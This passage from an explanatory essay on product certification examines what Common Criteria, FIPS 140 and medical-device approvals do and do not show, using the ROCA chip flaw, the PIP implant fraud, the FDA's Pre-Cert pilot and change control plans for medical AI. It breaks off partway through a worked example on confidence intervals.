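A firm with a certified management system can change its software every week and stay certified, but a security product's certificate names one version, which the vendor may replace within weeks. Certificates under both the Common Criteria and FIPS 140 work this way. Governments use the Common Criteria to choose products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems, while FIPS 140 covers only a product's cryptographic module.

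More than thirty countries recognise Common Criteria certificates under a joint arrangement. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) describes how Common Criteria evaluations work and fail, drawing partly on Patel's experience as an evaluator in an American testing laboratory. An evaluation takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### From security target to certificate

The vendor first writes a security target, which lists the product's security functions and states which parts of the product the laboratory will examine. The laboratory assumes that everything else works. If the vendor leaves password checks to the customer's own directory server, for example, the laboratory assumes that login is secure and does not test it.

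Vendors often base the security target on a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product. In the American scheme, a product must match its profile exactly. Many other countries grade evaluations by assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means the evaluators demanded more evidence, not that the product has more security functions.

Next, the evaluators unpack the product and follow the vendor's instructions until it reaches the evaluated configuration, the exact settings they will test. Much of their work is trying things the product should refuse, such as a connection with a faulty digital certificate. They also compare the product with the vendor's claims in the security target, which might list twelve encryption options when the device offers nine, perhaps because someone copied the list from an older model. Finally, they search public sources for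 known flaws that might affect the product and try to exploit them.

A national scheme reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. It publishes the security target and a certification report, but not the laboratory's full report. The scheme attests that an accredited laboratory examined one version of the product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its security target. The certificate does not cover features outside the evaluated boundary, other settings or later versions.

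Each certificate issued under the EUCC, the EU's own Common Criteria scheme, must state the product's version, the date of issue and the period of validity (EUR-Lex, 2025). Buyers can't tell from those details where the certificate's coverage ends, so the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) also requires the EU's cybersecurity agency to publish the security target.

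### Windows on a friendly network

In 2002 Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that the protection profile required little. It assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" whose members might breach security only casually or by accident, and it excluded determined, well-funded attackers. Shapiro therefore advised buyers not to connect the computer to the internet, not to use email, and not to install software from any developer they didn't completely trust.

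Shapiro also compared an EAL4 evaluation to an accounting audit in which the auditor checks that the paperwork exists but never checks the figures. The comparison is too harsh, since evaluators do test the product, but his point about the assumptions is hard to answer. The same profile applied to networks only if the entire network was under one management and the same constraints, a condition that no computer on the open internet meets. The passage stating this requirement is quoted in TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005), which discusses later certificates for Microsoft products.

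Shapiro conceded that this was the most complete profile for operating systems at the time, and that commercial Unix systems and Linux were no better. Even so, the profile described the risk it addressed as "moderate". *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Shapiro, 2002) attributes this to a form of grade inflation, in which people in the Common Criteria community slightly overstated the levels because they feared buyers would think assurance impossibly difficult. A buyer who took the certificate to mean that Windows was safe on the internet had misread it even before Microsoft changed anything.

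Narrow assumptions do not explain every failure. Steven Murdoch, Mike Bond and Ross Anderson wrote in 2012 about a certified device on which shoppers enter their PINs. The people who relied on the device could not read its certification report. As Patel recounts, an attacker could defeat it by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal communication line. According to Patel, nobody at the laboratory had thought of such a cheap attack. Evaluations based on protection profiles usually assume an attacker with limited time, public knowledge and standard equipment, which certainly includes a paperclip. Since the device is meant to protect PINs, the missed attack was probably an audit gap.

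### Matching certificates with known flaws

Cases like these cannot show how common flaws are in certified products. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and automatically matched the products with the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public list of known flaws.

Matching was difficult mainly because the same product often has different names in the two sources. For each flaw, the database gives the vendor, product and version affected. The researchers' program accepted a match only if the vendor was the same, the version numbers agreed and the product's name was similar enough to the certificate's title. For example, a database entry for version 5.1 could match a certified version 5.1.2. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found 89% of them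 correct. The program also misses some flaws, so its counts are probably too low.

It found at least one flaw for 88 active and 274 archived certificates, about 7% of the total. Of these flaws, 59% became public after certification. Updates did not necessarily introduce them, because a flaw discovered in 2020 may already have been in the version that a laboratory tested in 2018. The other 41% were public before the certification date, but this does not prove that laboratories approved products with known flaws. The vendor may have fixed the flaw in the certified version, or the affected part may have been outside the boundary, and the public documents often don't give enough detail to tell.

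The researchers also tested whether products with stricter evaluations had fewer or less severe flaws, counting only flaws that became public while the certificate was valid. They used a rank correlation, rho, which is −1 if a higher evaluation level always goes with fewer or less severe flaws, and 0 if there is no tendency either way.

| Level of | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
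|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Scope of configuration management | −0.07 | −0.35 |

Products with a higher assurance level had less severe flaws on average, but almost as many. Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship with severity strong. That seems overstated, because a correlation of −0.28 means that the assurance level accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the severity rankings.

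As with Cyber Essentials, even this modest relationship may come from differences between the vendors or their products rather than from the evaluation. The severity result is also based only on the small minority of products with a known flaw, since the others have no severity to average. The study has no comparison group of similar uncertified products, so it can't show whether certified products are safer.

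Two limitations make the results harder to interpret. Smart card makers rarely report flaws to the database, so the researchers found only two distinct flaws for smart cards and left them out of the analysis. The program also cannot determine what a product's evaluation covered. The evaluation of one certified network camera assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to its local network. If someone found a flaw in the camera's network connection, the program would count it against the certificate, even though the certificate was never meant to cover such an attack.

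### From a certified chip to Estonia's identity cards

One of the two smart-card flaws was ROCA, which researchers revealed in 2017. It affected chips from the German manufacturer Infineon that generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. The flaw let attackers work out a user's private key from the public key, which anyone may see. The chips had certificates at high assurance levels, for which the evaluators had considered very capable attackers.

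Smart-card certificates build on one another. Infineon supplied the chip and its encryption library. Other companies built card platforms on top of these and got their own certificates, which cited the chip's certificate. To find out whether its identity cards were vulnerable, a government had to trace these citations from the card's certificate back to the chip's.

On 20 June 2017, an affected Austrian health-technology provider issued a memo that went to all EU member states. It named two vulnerable card products and a company that built card platforms, but did not mention Infineon. The Estonian government did not realise from the memo that its own cards were affected. It learned of the problem in early September, shortly before municipal elections in which Estonians could use the cards to vote online.

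Janovsky and colleagues later tried to trace the connection from the memo. They followed the two products to two chip certificates, which more than a hundred other certificates cited. None of these was for Estonia's card, because the card contained a different chip with the same library. To find it, someone had to recognise that the library was the common factor and look for every chip that used it, and the researchers who did so already knew the answer.

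The certificates became misleading without any change to the cards. Under the definitions of the five gaps, this was an audit gap because the evaluators missed a serious weakness, although nobody had yet published the attack. For such cases, the EUCC now has a procedure that allows the certifier to reassess an unchanged product when the threats to it change. According to the European Commission, the certifier should then confirm the certificate or issue one with a later expiry date if the product passes, and withdraw the certificate if it fails. Reassessment would help buyers only after someone had identified the affected products.

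### A validated version or a fixed one?

Once a flaw is public, the vendor usually fixes it in a new version, which the certificate does not cover. Patel sorts the failures of Common Criteria evaluations into nine classes and traces seven to decisions that vendors could have made differently. For example, a vendor's instructions might omit the step that saves a security setting, so the setting is lost at the first restart. Patel attributes a product's drift from its certified state to the evaluation method itself, because a laboratory certifies one version in one configuration. A patch changes the version, and an administrator might change the configuration by enabling an old encryption option for one customer and forgetting to turn it off. Patel's classes come from public records and one evaluator's experience between 2019 and 2021, so they do not show how common each failure is.

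According to the US agency NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated 4 December 2026), the patched version of a validated module is not itself validated, because nobody has tested the changed code, though the original version stays validated. NIST still strongly recommends patching, but leaves the decision to each organisation. It urges vendors to send the new version to a laboratory quickly, and offers an expedited review if the change fixes a published vulnerability.

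Federal agencies have to use validated modules, so this advice puts them in a difficult position, which NIST itself calls a dilemma. Suppose an agency's web gateway contains version 1.0 of a validated module. Researchers publish a flaw that lets attackers read data from the gateway's memory, and the vendor releases version 1.1 the same day. Validating it will take six months. If attackers have a 2% chance of exploiting the flaw in any given month, the chance that they do so at least once before validation is:

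1 − 0.98^6 ≈ 11%

The administrator has to compare this with the chance that the untested fix causes an equally serious problem. If that chance is 1%, the agency is much safer with the patch. Keeping version 1.0 would make sense mainly in special cases, such as when the flaw affects a function the agency has switched off.

An auditor who only compared version numbers with the certificate would wrongly pass the agency that left the vulnerability open and give a nonconformity to the one that fixed it. The second agency could cite NIST's advice in its defence, especially if it had recorded its reasons and asked the vendor when version 1.1 would go to a laboratory.

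### How long does validation take now?

*Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) reports that in recent years testing and validation could take up to two years. It attributes the delays to limited staff, incomplete submissions and unclear documents. Vendors often release new versions of encryption software every few weeks or months.

The queue has become shorter since then. Janovsky's team keeps daily copies of NIST's list of modules in process. In those copies, the list had 244 modules on 25 July 2026 (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026) and 201 on 7 September. By 30 November, NIST's own list (2026) was down to 181.

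Waits for a reviewer also seem to have fallen. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel module shows that the module spent at least 341 days on the list, 250 of them waiting for a review that began in February 2026. On 30 November, 13 of the modules that NIST displayed were waiting for a review, nine of them for less than five weeks. The other four, all from the memory-chip maker SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025. NIST may not be responsible for that delay, because a laboratory has to pay NIST's fee before a review can start. None of the modules under review had been at that stage for much more than four months.

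After the review, NIST's reviewers send comments to the laboratory, which may need answers from the vendor. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) announced that the software company SafeLogic had submitted a module on 19 May. On 30 November, 195 days later, NIST and the laboratory were still settling comments on it.

These lists are an imperfect guide to how long a vendor will wait. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, vendors and laboratories choose whether to appear on them. The lists also leave out finished modules, so a count on any one day overrepresents slow cases. They still suggest that a new module now often takes months rather than years after submission. But they do not separate new modules from urgent fixes, so our administrator cannot use them to predict when version 1.1 will be validated.

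### Reviewing less, or reviewing faster

Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, an article from a consultancy, reports that only 19 modules had completed validation under FIPS 140-3 since NIST began accepting them in 2022. NIST first tried to shorten the queue by introducing interim validation, which used a less rigorous review. According to atsec's *final call to submit for interim validation*, a notice from a testing laboratory, interim certificates therefore gave less assurance, and they lasted two years instead of five. NIST stopped accepting submissions for them after 1 December 2024.

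Interim validation was a reasonable emergency measure, since a lightly reviewed module is probably better than one that agencies cannot buy. But if a vendor patched a flaw in a module with an interim certificate, the patched version was unvalidated, just as it would have been with a full certificate.

NIST's current project tries to save time without reducing the requirements. Celi and colleagues describe three main changes:

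- A filter selects the test requirements that apply to each type of module, so that reviewers don't have to decide this case by case.
- Laboratories submit their evidence in a standard format to a server, which immediately points out anything missing.
- The server also builds the module's public security policy from a template.

NIST is introducing these tools into its validation programme during 2026. They should help with incomplete submissions and unclear documents, two of the three causes of delay, and may leave reviewers more time for other work. A laboratory still has to test the module, and a person still has to check that the submission makes sense, for example that it doesn't list a network switch as software.

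The project will not help much with urgent fixes yet. Celi and colleagues designed the tools for new modules and left submissions that only fix published vulnerabilities to a later phase. They expect the same techniques to work for these submissions. This seems plausible, because a small change to a validated module should need less new evidence than a whole module, but they have not demonstrated it.

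### Can a certificate cover future patches?

Common Criteria schemes use a procedure called assurance continuity to extend a certificate to a changed product. A scheme can accept a minor change without repeating the evaluation, so a vendor can quickly correct its manual under the existing certificate. The EUCC defines a major change as one that may adversely affect the assurance in the certificate, and the European Commission says that such a change should lead to a re-evaluation. Its examples include fixing an exploitable vulnerability. Re-evaluation is useful because a hurried security fix can introduce a new flaw, but it also makes customers wait for an urgent fix.

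Assurance continuity has not always led to prompt fixes either. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products in which a flaw had become public since certification. One vendor took three years to fix three flaws that were public before the product was first certified. In another case, the vendor updated the instructions to keep a vulnerable feature switched off, which suggests that the flaw remained. Several updates dismissed flaws as outside the boundary, but the supporting analysis was confidential. The researchers recommend publishing it, which would help buyers.

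The EUCC rules, according to the text on Lexaris, also allow assurance continuity to cover patches that a vendor applies under a patch management process, if the evaluators assessed that process and the certification includes it. A laboratory can therefore examine in advance how the vendor prepares and distributes patches. This is optional, so a buyer would need to check whether a certificate includes it.

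Like a management-system certificate, this covers a process, and a certified process can still produce a bad patch. Re-evaluation remains important when a flaw is exploitable because it examines the changed product itself.

### Products that never stand still

Even a fast review cannot keep up with very frequent releases. If a vendor releases a new version every two weeks and validation takes six months, the validated version is about 13 releases old when the certificate arrives. With a one-month review, it would still be two releases old.

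Vendors can avoid part of this problem through design. A vendor that keeps its encryption in a small, separate module can update the rest of the product without changing the validated code, although NIST warns that a patch can also change the environment the module runs in. Patel gives similar advice for Common Criteria products and suggests that vendors tell customers which updates preserve the evaluated configuration. Patel also proposes a command that lets an administrator check whether a device is still in that configuration, and some vendors already supply tools for this. A customer who ran the check every night would notice a forgotten setting the next morning.

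Cloud services are harder to certify because the vendor runs the only copy and may change it every day. Patel considers two alternatives to certifying a fixed version. A scheme could certify the process that produces new versions and have laboratories test occasional samples, but a buyer would then know less about the version in use. Or it could certify a small core that rarely changes, without giving any assurance about the software around it. No scheme has made either idea workable yet.

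The requirements in a protection profile depend on lists, such as the encryption options that a firewall is supposed to offer. An evaluator can try every option on that list, but nobody can list everything that a learned model might do. If the firewall uses a model to recognise malicious traffic and the vendor retrains it every night, the firewall runs a new version each day that no laboratory has tested.

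A scheme could require every new model to catch 99% of a fixed set of attacks, and the vendor could run that test automatically each night. But the vendor might train the model on the test set, and attackers would look for traffic that the model misses. The laboratory would have to keep adding new attacks, some of them secret, to keep the result useful. Patel leaves open what such a model should be required to do and how an evaluator should test it. Researchers have begun to study how to keep the evidence for learned systems up to date, but a scheme first has to specify what evidence it requires.

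## What does an approved quality system show about a medical device?

Regulators or notified bodies check how a medical device manufacturer works, and for riskier devices they usually examine the product's design as well. For the first check, manufacturers rely on ISO 13485 for the quality system and IEC 62304 for developing and maintaining software. Both are process standards, and neither sets a level of performance that a device must reach.

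### Two standards for how a firm works

Under ISO 13485, a manufacturer must control its design work, purchasing, production and complaints, train its staff, and keep records that let it trace what it has made. It must correct poor practices as well as faulty products. The US device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives an example in *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024). If a moulding process normally has a 5% rejection rate and the rate rises to 10%, the manufacturer must investigate. The requirement depends on the firm's own normal rate, so a competitor that has always rejected 10% of its parts would not have to investigate for that reason.

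IEC 62304 sorts software into three classes by the harm that a failure could cause. When choosing the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a programming error. The manufacturer is allowed to consider safeguards outside the software.

| Class | Possible harm, after outside safeguards | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, or no unacceptable risk | Plan the work, write requirements, test the finished software, control changes, fix problems |
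| B | Injury that is not serious | The same, and design the software's architecture, check each unit and test the units together |
| C | Death or serious injury | The same as B, and write a detailed design for each unit and its interfaces |

Software that calculates insulin doses would be in class C if a wrong dose could kill and nothing else would stop that dose. If a separate device capped the dose so that the worst outcome was a minor injury, the manufacturer could put the software in class B and do less design work.

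A higher safety class under IEC 62304 requires more work but does not set a maximum error rate. If one company's program misses 5% of tumours on X-ray images and another's misses 15%, both companies could still conform to the standard, because each tests its software against its own requirements. To find out which program is better, a hospital would need clinical test results.

### How the standards enter the law

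In the EU, most manufacturers that need a notified body choose to have it certify their quality system and review technical documents about their devices. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, says EU law does not strictly require an ISO 13485 certificate for this, but sees no sense in doing without one because the standard covers nearly all the legal requirements for a quality system. For software, EU law requires development in line with the state of the art, and manufacturers usually follow IEC 62304 to show that they meet this requirement.

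The FDA made ISO 13485 part of American law on 2 February 2026, replacing most of its own quality-system rules from 1996. It considered the two sets of requirements substantially similar, so it expected the change mainly to reduce duplicated work for manufacturers, saving them more than $500 million a year.

An ISO 13485 certificate has little legal weight in the United States. According to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* page, the agency does not require or issue these certificates, and holding one does not exempt a manufacturer from inspection. FDA inspectors judge the quality system themselves. The new rule also lets them read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which manufacturers could withhold under the old rule. The FDA does accept some audits from a joint programme with four other countries in place of its own routine inspections.

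The FDA adopted only the 2016 edition of ISO 13485. If ISO revises the standard, the agency will have to decide whether to adopt the new edition and, if so, go through the formal process of amending its regulation. This adds to the delay between changes in technology and changes in the rules, and manufacturers that sell in several countries might have to satisfy two editions in the meantime.

A good quality system does not by itself permit a manufacturer to sell a device in the United States. Many moderate-risk devices reach the market through a 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or make it less safe or effective.

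A 510(k) clearance is based on a comparison with an older device. It is not a certificate, though companies sometimes advertise it as one, because no independent body attests that the device meets a standard. FDA regulations treat it as misleading to suggest that clearance means official approval. The comparison is also only as informative as the older device, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one.

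### The wrong silicone

The clearest test of what an approved quality system shows is the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in October 2002, March 2004 and December 2007. By 2004 the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, so TÜV also had to examine the design. PIP's design file named a silicone gel from the supplier Nusil, and TÜV certified the design.

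The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, recounts that criminal investigators traced PIP's first use of an unauthorised gel to October 2002, the month of the first renewal. French inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. The gel could cause inflammation and the implants tended to rupture early, so the health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution. In 2016, an appeal court convicted PIP's managers of aggravated deception and fraud.

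According to the documents TÜV approved, the manufacturer filled its implants with Nusil gel. The approval was therefore little evidence about an implant in a patient's body unless someone checked that the factory followed those documents.

### What the EU court required of notified bodies

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. According to the record before the German courts, TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never inspected business records or had the implants inspected. Two courts rejected her claim. The second held that regular announced visits were enough when nothing suggested improper production, and that TÜV's work was not meant to protect patients.

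Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court to interpret the 1993 directive on medical devices, which applied at the time. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017):

- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records.
- If there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations, which included deciding whether the certificate could stand.
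- The purpose of the notified body's work was to protect the people who use the devices, but national law determined whether they could claim compensation from it.

The first answer follows from the directive's wording, which said notified bodies "may" make unannounced visits. TÜV's side argued that this left the choice to the notified body. The judges accepted that notified bodies needed some discretion, because the directive required them to be independent and expert. But they held that the duty to withdraw unjustified certificates would be "a dead letter" if a notified body could ignore signs of trouble.

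The weakness of this compromise is that a notified body that never reads invoices is less likely to find the evidence that would oblige it to read them. How well the compromise works therefore depends on what counts as evidence and how hard an auditor has to look before anything seems wrong. Schmitt lost her case when it returned to Germany, where the courts had found no warning signs that TÜV should have acted on.

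### What the French courts found in the purchase records

French judges disagreed for years about whether TÜV was at fault. The table gives the history of two groups of claims, based on notices from the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) and the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021).

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court, first group | TÜV is liable |
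| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, first group | TÜV was not at fault |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation, first group | Overturns the 2015 decision |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court, second group | TÜV is liable |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, second group | Confirms that TÜV is liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court, first group | TÜV is liable, but only for part of the period |
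| May 2023 | Cour de cassation, both groups | Confirms the fault, but partly overturns both decisions |

In February 2021 the Aix court accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed a provisional payment of €3,000 to each for anxiety. It rejected claims from 6,205 others because their documents did not show that they had the model TÜV certified.

The French judges relied on evidence that the German record lacked. Auditors from the TÜV group had checked PIP's purchasing department during audits between November 2004 and February 2009, and told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of an audit. PIP removed its purchases of unauthorised gel from its computer records but did not falsify the figures for Nusil gel. Those figures showed that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 implants. If each implant held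 300 grams, PIP would have needed about six tonnes of gel.

The Cour de cassation held that this was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unauthorised gel only when they knew auditors were coming. The auditors could also have asked Nusil how much it had delivered.

TÜV replied that the comparison was much harder than it sounds because PIP bought many raw materials and made several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to pick out the relevant gel and products, then allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. TÜV also argued that auditors normally work from samples, and that PIP's reported rupture rate, about 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, was in line with other manufacturers'.

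These are reasonable objections to a duty to reconcile every purchase at every audit. They are much weaker for 2004, because an auditor who saw no purchases of the main ingredient only needed to ask where the gel was coming from. The purchase records mattered so much because the rupture rate was normal, so complaints from patients would not have revealed the fraud for years.

In a second judgment on the same day, the Cour de cassation (2023) pointed to other warning signs. The auditors had recorded large and repeated departures from the approved quality system in sterilisation, incident reporting and complaint handling. TÜV's French subsidiary, whose auditors signed the final reports, had played down these departures and recommended keeping the certificate, while growing closer to PIP.

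TÜV has disputed its liability throughout. After the Paris decision, its lawyer said the ruling contradicted both the EU court and a January 2021 decision of the Versailles appeal court, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*. In 2023 the Cour de cassation settled that TÜV was at fault but left open some questions about which losses it had to pay for. It found that the Aix judges had contradicted themselves by holding TÜV liable for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began.

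### An audit gap, and what the EU changed

When PIP switched gels in 2002, its factory no longer matched what TÜV had approved. By November 2004, auditors had examined the purchasing department but had not acted on records that made no sense. If a patient took the CE mark, the manufacturer's sign that a product meets EU law, to mean that someone had tested the gel in implants like hers, she read more into the mark than it showed.

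Outdated technical standards did not cause the failure. The approved design already required the right gel, and comparing purchases with production is an old accounting technique. A newer edition of ISO 13485 would not have helped if auditors had still overlooked the missing purchases. A critic could fairly blame the directive for leaving unannounced visits optional, but that was a weakness in the rules for auditors, not in the requirements for implants. New technology did not cause this weakness either, because legislators had already thought of such visits in 1993.

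The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which has applied since May 2021, made several of these checks compulsory:

- Notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, and test samples of the devices or of what is on the production line.
- For devices in the highest risk class, surveillance must include tests of essential materials and, where appropriate, a check that the quantities bought match the finished devices.
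- A lead auditor should not normally audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

The quantity check is probably the most useful against another fraud like PIP's, because a manufacturer that began cheating just after an unannounced visit might not have another visit for five years. None of the three checks requires auditors to know about a new technology. French case law also still matters. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) advises notified bodies that the duties from the 2018 ruling add to those in the regulation.

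### Could the FDA approve the firm instead of the software?

While European courts were deciding how closely an auditor must examine a product, the FDA was considering less extensive reviews for some products. Software firms update their products often, and the agency thought a legal framework from 1976 was poorly suited to such products. In July 2017 it launched the Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, to find out whether it could assess a firm once, shorten its reviews of that firm's products, and then monitor their performance in use.

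Nine companies took part in the FDA's pilot: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. According to the FDA's concluding report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the agency stopped at nine because of a law meant to limit paperwork. Under that law, an agency needs approval from another part of government before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions.

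The FDA judged firms on five "excellence principles": patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture. It divided these into twelve areas of work, such as risk management, change control and testing. Its staff interviewed engineers, clinicians and managers, and collected 250 indicators and metrics in nine categories, including defects, complaints, security and how often firms had to withdraw a new release.

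The appraisers found that some firms could show they followed their documented processes. More mature firms could show they monitored indicators to keep their devices safe, and the most mature could name times when the data had led them to improve a device or a process. The FDA learned more from such data than from the written procedures alone.

### Two kinds of test

The FDA first tried the method on submissions it had already reviewed. It replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of the firm's appraisal and asked whether reviewers still had enough information. *FDA Validates Streamlined Review of SaMD Under PreCert Pilot* (Mulero, 2019) reported the agency's view that these tests supported a shorter review.

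The final report is more cautious. Reviewers could use either a short statement that the firm was precertified, with nothing more to check, or a detailed account of the appraisal. Medium-length summaries worked worst and "prompted more questions than they answered", especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. A buyer who receives a one-page summary of a supplier's audit may have the same difficulty.

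For the second kind of test, the FDA used new products from volunteer firms. Each product went through the normal review, while staff put together a mock file using the Pre-Cert method to see whether it would support the same decision. The normal review always determined whether the firm could sell the product, so the experiment put no patients at extra risk.

These tests had to use the De Novo route, which is for new types of low- or moderate-risk device that have no suitable comparator on the market, and few products qualified. The route also created a legal problem. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it sets conditions for that type of device, and later manufacturers can get 510(k) clearance by comparing their products with the first one. Any special conditions written for a Pre-Cert firm would therefore have applied to competitors whose organisations the FDA had never appraised.

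### Why the FDA stopped

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that the approach was not practical under its existing legal powers. It could not limit the new conditions to the firms in the pilot or make those firms supply more information than the law already required. The firms volunteered a lot of information, but in forms that were hard to compare.

Some of the reasons were not legal. The FDA had started its appraisals without fixed criteria to avoid restricting the design too early, and the results were too vague to support decisions. It also found that an appraisal of the firm could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were especially valuable for new and higher-risk ones.

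The FDA based the pilot on the premise that firms which consistently follow good processes produce safe and effective software. The pilot neither established this premise nor showed that appraising firms is useless. To test the premise, the agency would have needed to appraise many firms, good and bad, and compare how often their products failed or harmed patients. The pilot had only nine volunteer firms with few eligible products, so it could not provide that comparison.

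The FDA nevertheless suggested that a thorough appraisal could cover what a firm's products have in common, such as how the firm tests and releases software. Reviewers could then concentrate on each device's clinical results, its cybersecurity and anything else they could not learn from the firm's general practices. Congress would have to pass a law to allow this, and the FDA proposed that the new route could exist alongside the established ones.

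## Can a regulator approve changes to medical software in advance?

After the FDA ended its Pre-Cert pilot, manufacturers still had to decide for each software update whether they needed a new 510(k) clearance. US regulations require one if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or greatly alters its intended use. This rule covers improvements too, so a manufacturer that makes its software much more accurate has to apply.

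The manufacturer itself decides whether a software change needs a new clearance, using a flowchart in the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). If it concludes that the change doesn't, it tests the update, records its reasons and releases it. The FDA may not learn of the update until an inspector asks for the records or the manufacturer next applies for clearance.

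### A security patch and a retrained model

Suppose a company sells intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm becomes dangerous. In May it fixes a security flaw, and in June it retrains the detection model on new recordings. The table shows how the company would answer the FDA's questions.

| Question about the change | Security patch | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
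| Does it only strengthen cybersecurity? | Yes, so record it and release it | No |
| Does it only restore the software to its cleared specification? | | No |
| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control? | | Possibly |
| Does it require a new or different safeguard against serious harm? | | Possibly |
| Could it significantly affect clinical performance? | | Yes, so apply for a new clearance |

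The company can release the patch immediately if its own analysis shows that it affects nothing else. If the patch delayed the alarm, the company would have to answer the remaining questions. A patched encryption module, by contrast, loses its validated status until a laboratory has tested it.

The retrained model needs a new clearance because it changes how often the software misses a dangerous rhythm or raises a false alarm. It needs clearance even if it tests well, because the rule concerns what a change could do. The company also can't avoid the requirement by making many small changes, because it has to compare each version with the one the FDA last cleared. If six updates each lowered sensitivity (the share of dangerous rhythms the software detects) by half a percentage point, the company would have to treat the sixth as a three-point drop.

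A company that often retrained its model would usually have a newer version waiting for approval, as vendors of certified security products do. But manufacturers generally keep their models fixed, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after it goes on sale. This is also risky, because a fixed model can become less accurate as patients, equipment and treatments change.

### A plan in three parts

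In December 2022, three months after Pre-Cert ended, Congress added Section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission, as long as the device keeps its intended use. If a competitor seeks clearance by comparing its product with the device, it must use the version the FDA reviewed, not a later one made under the plan.

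Section 515C covers all kinds of device, but the FDA wrote its first detailed advice for AI. It published *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) in December 2024 and replaced it with a new edition (2025) the following August. Both editions recommend the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
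- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change.
- The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes, and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

In the 2024 edition, the FDA recommends keeping to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These might include retraining a model to make it more accurate, supporting another make of scanner, or improving results for a patient group on which there was previously too little data. The protocol should set the pass marks in advance and keep the test data separate from the training data. The impact assessment should cover the effect of each change alone and of all the changes combined.

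The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must follow an approved plan. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease, have updated it under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers had to check that the new version was not worse for particular groups of patients.

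### Which updates pass?

As an invented example, a program marks suspected fractures on adults' wrist X-rays for a radiologist to check. The manufacturer has a locked test set of 1,000 X-rays with a fracture and 1,000 without, which its developers never see. On this set, the cleared version finds 90% of the fractures (its sensitivity) and leaves 85% of the unfractured wrists unmarked (its specificity).

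The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model on more X-rays of adults' wrists and to support two named makes of X-ray machine. Any new version must have a sensitivity above 88% and a specificity above 80%. Because test results vary by chance, the plan applies these floors to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval:

lower limit = p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

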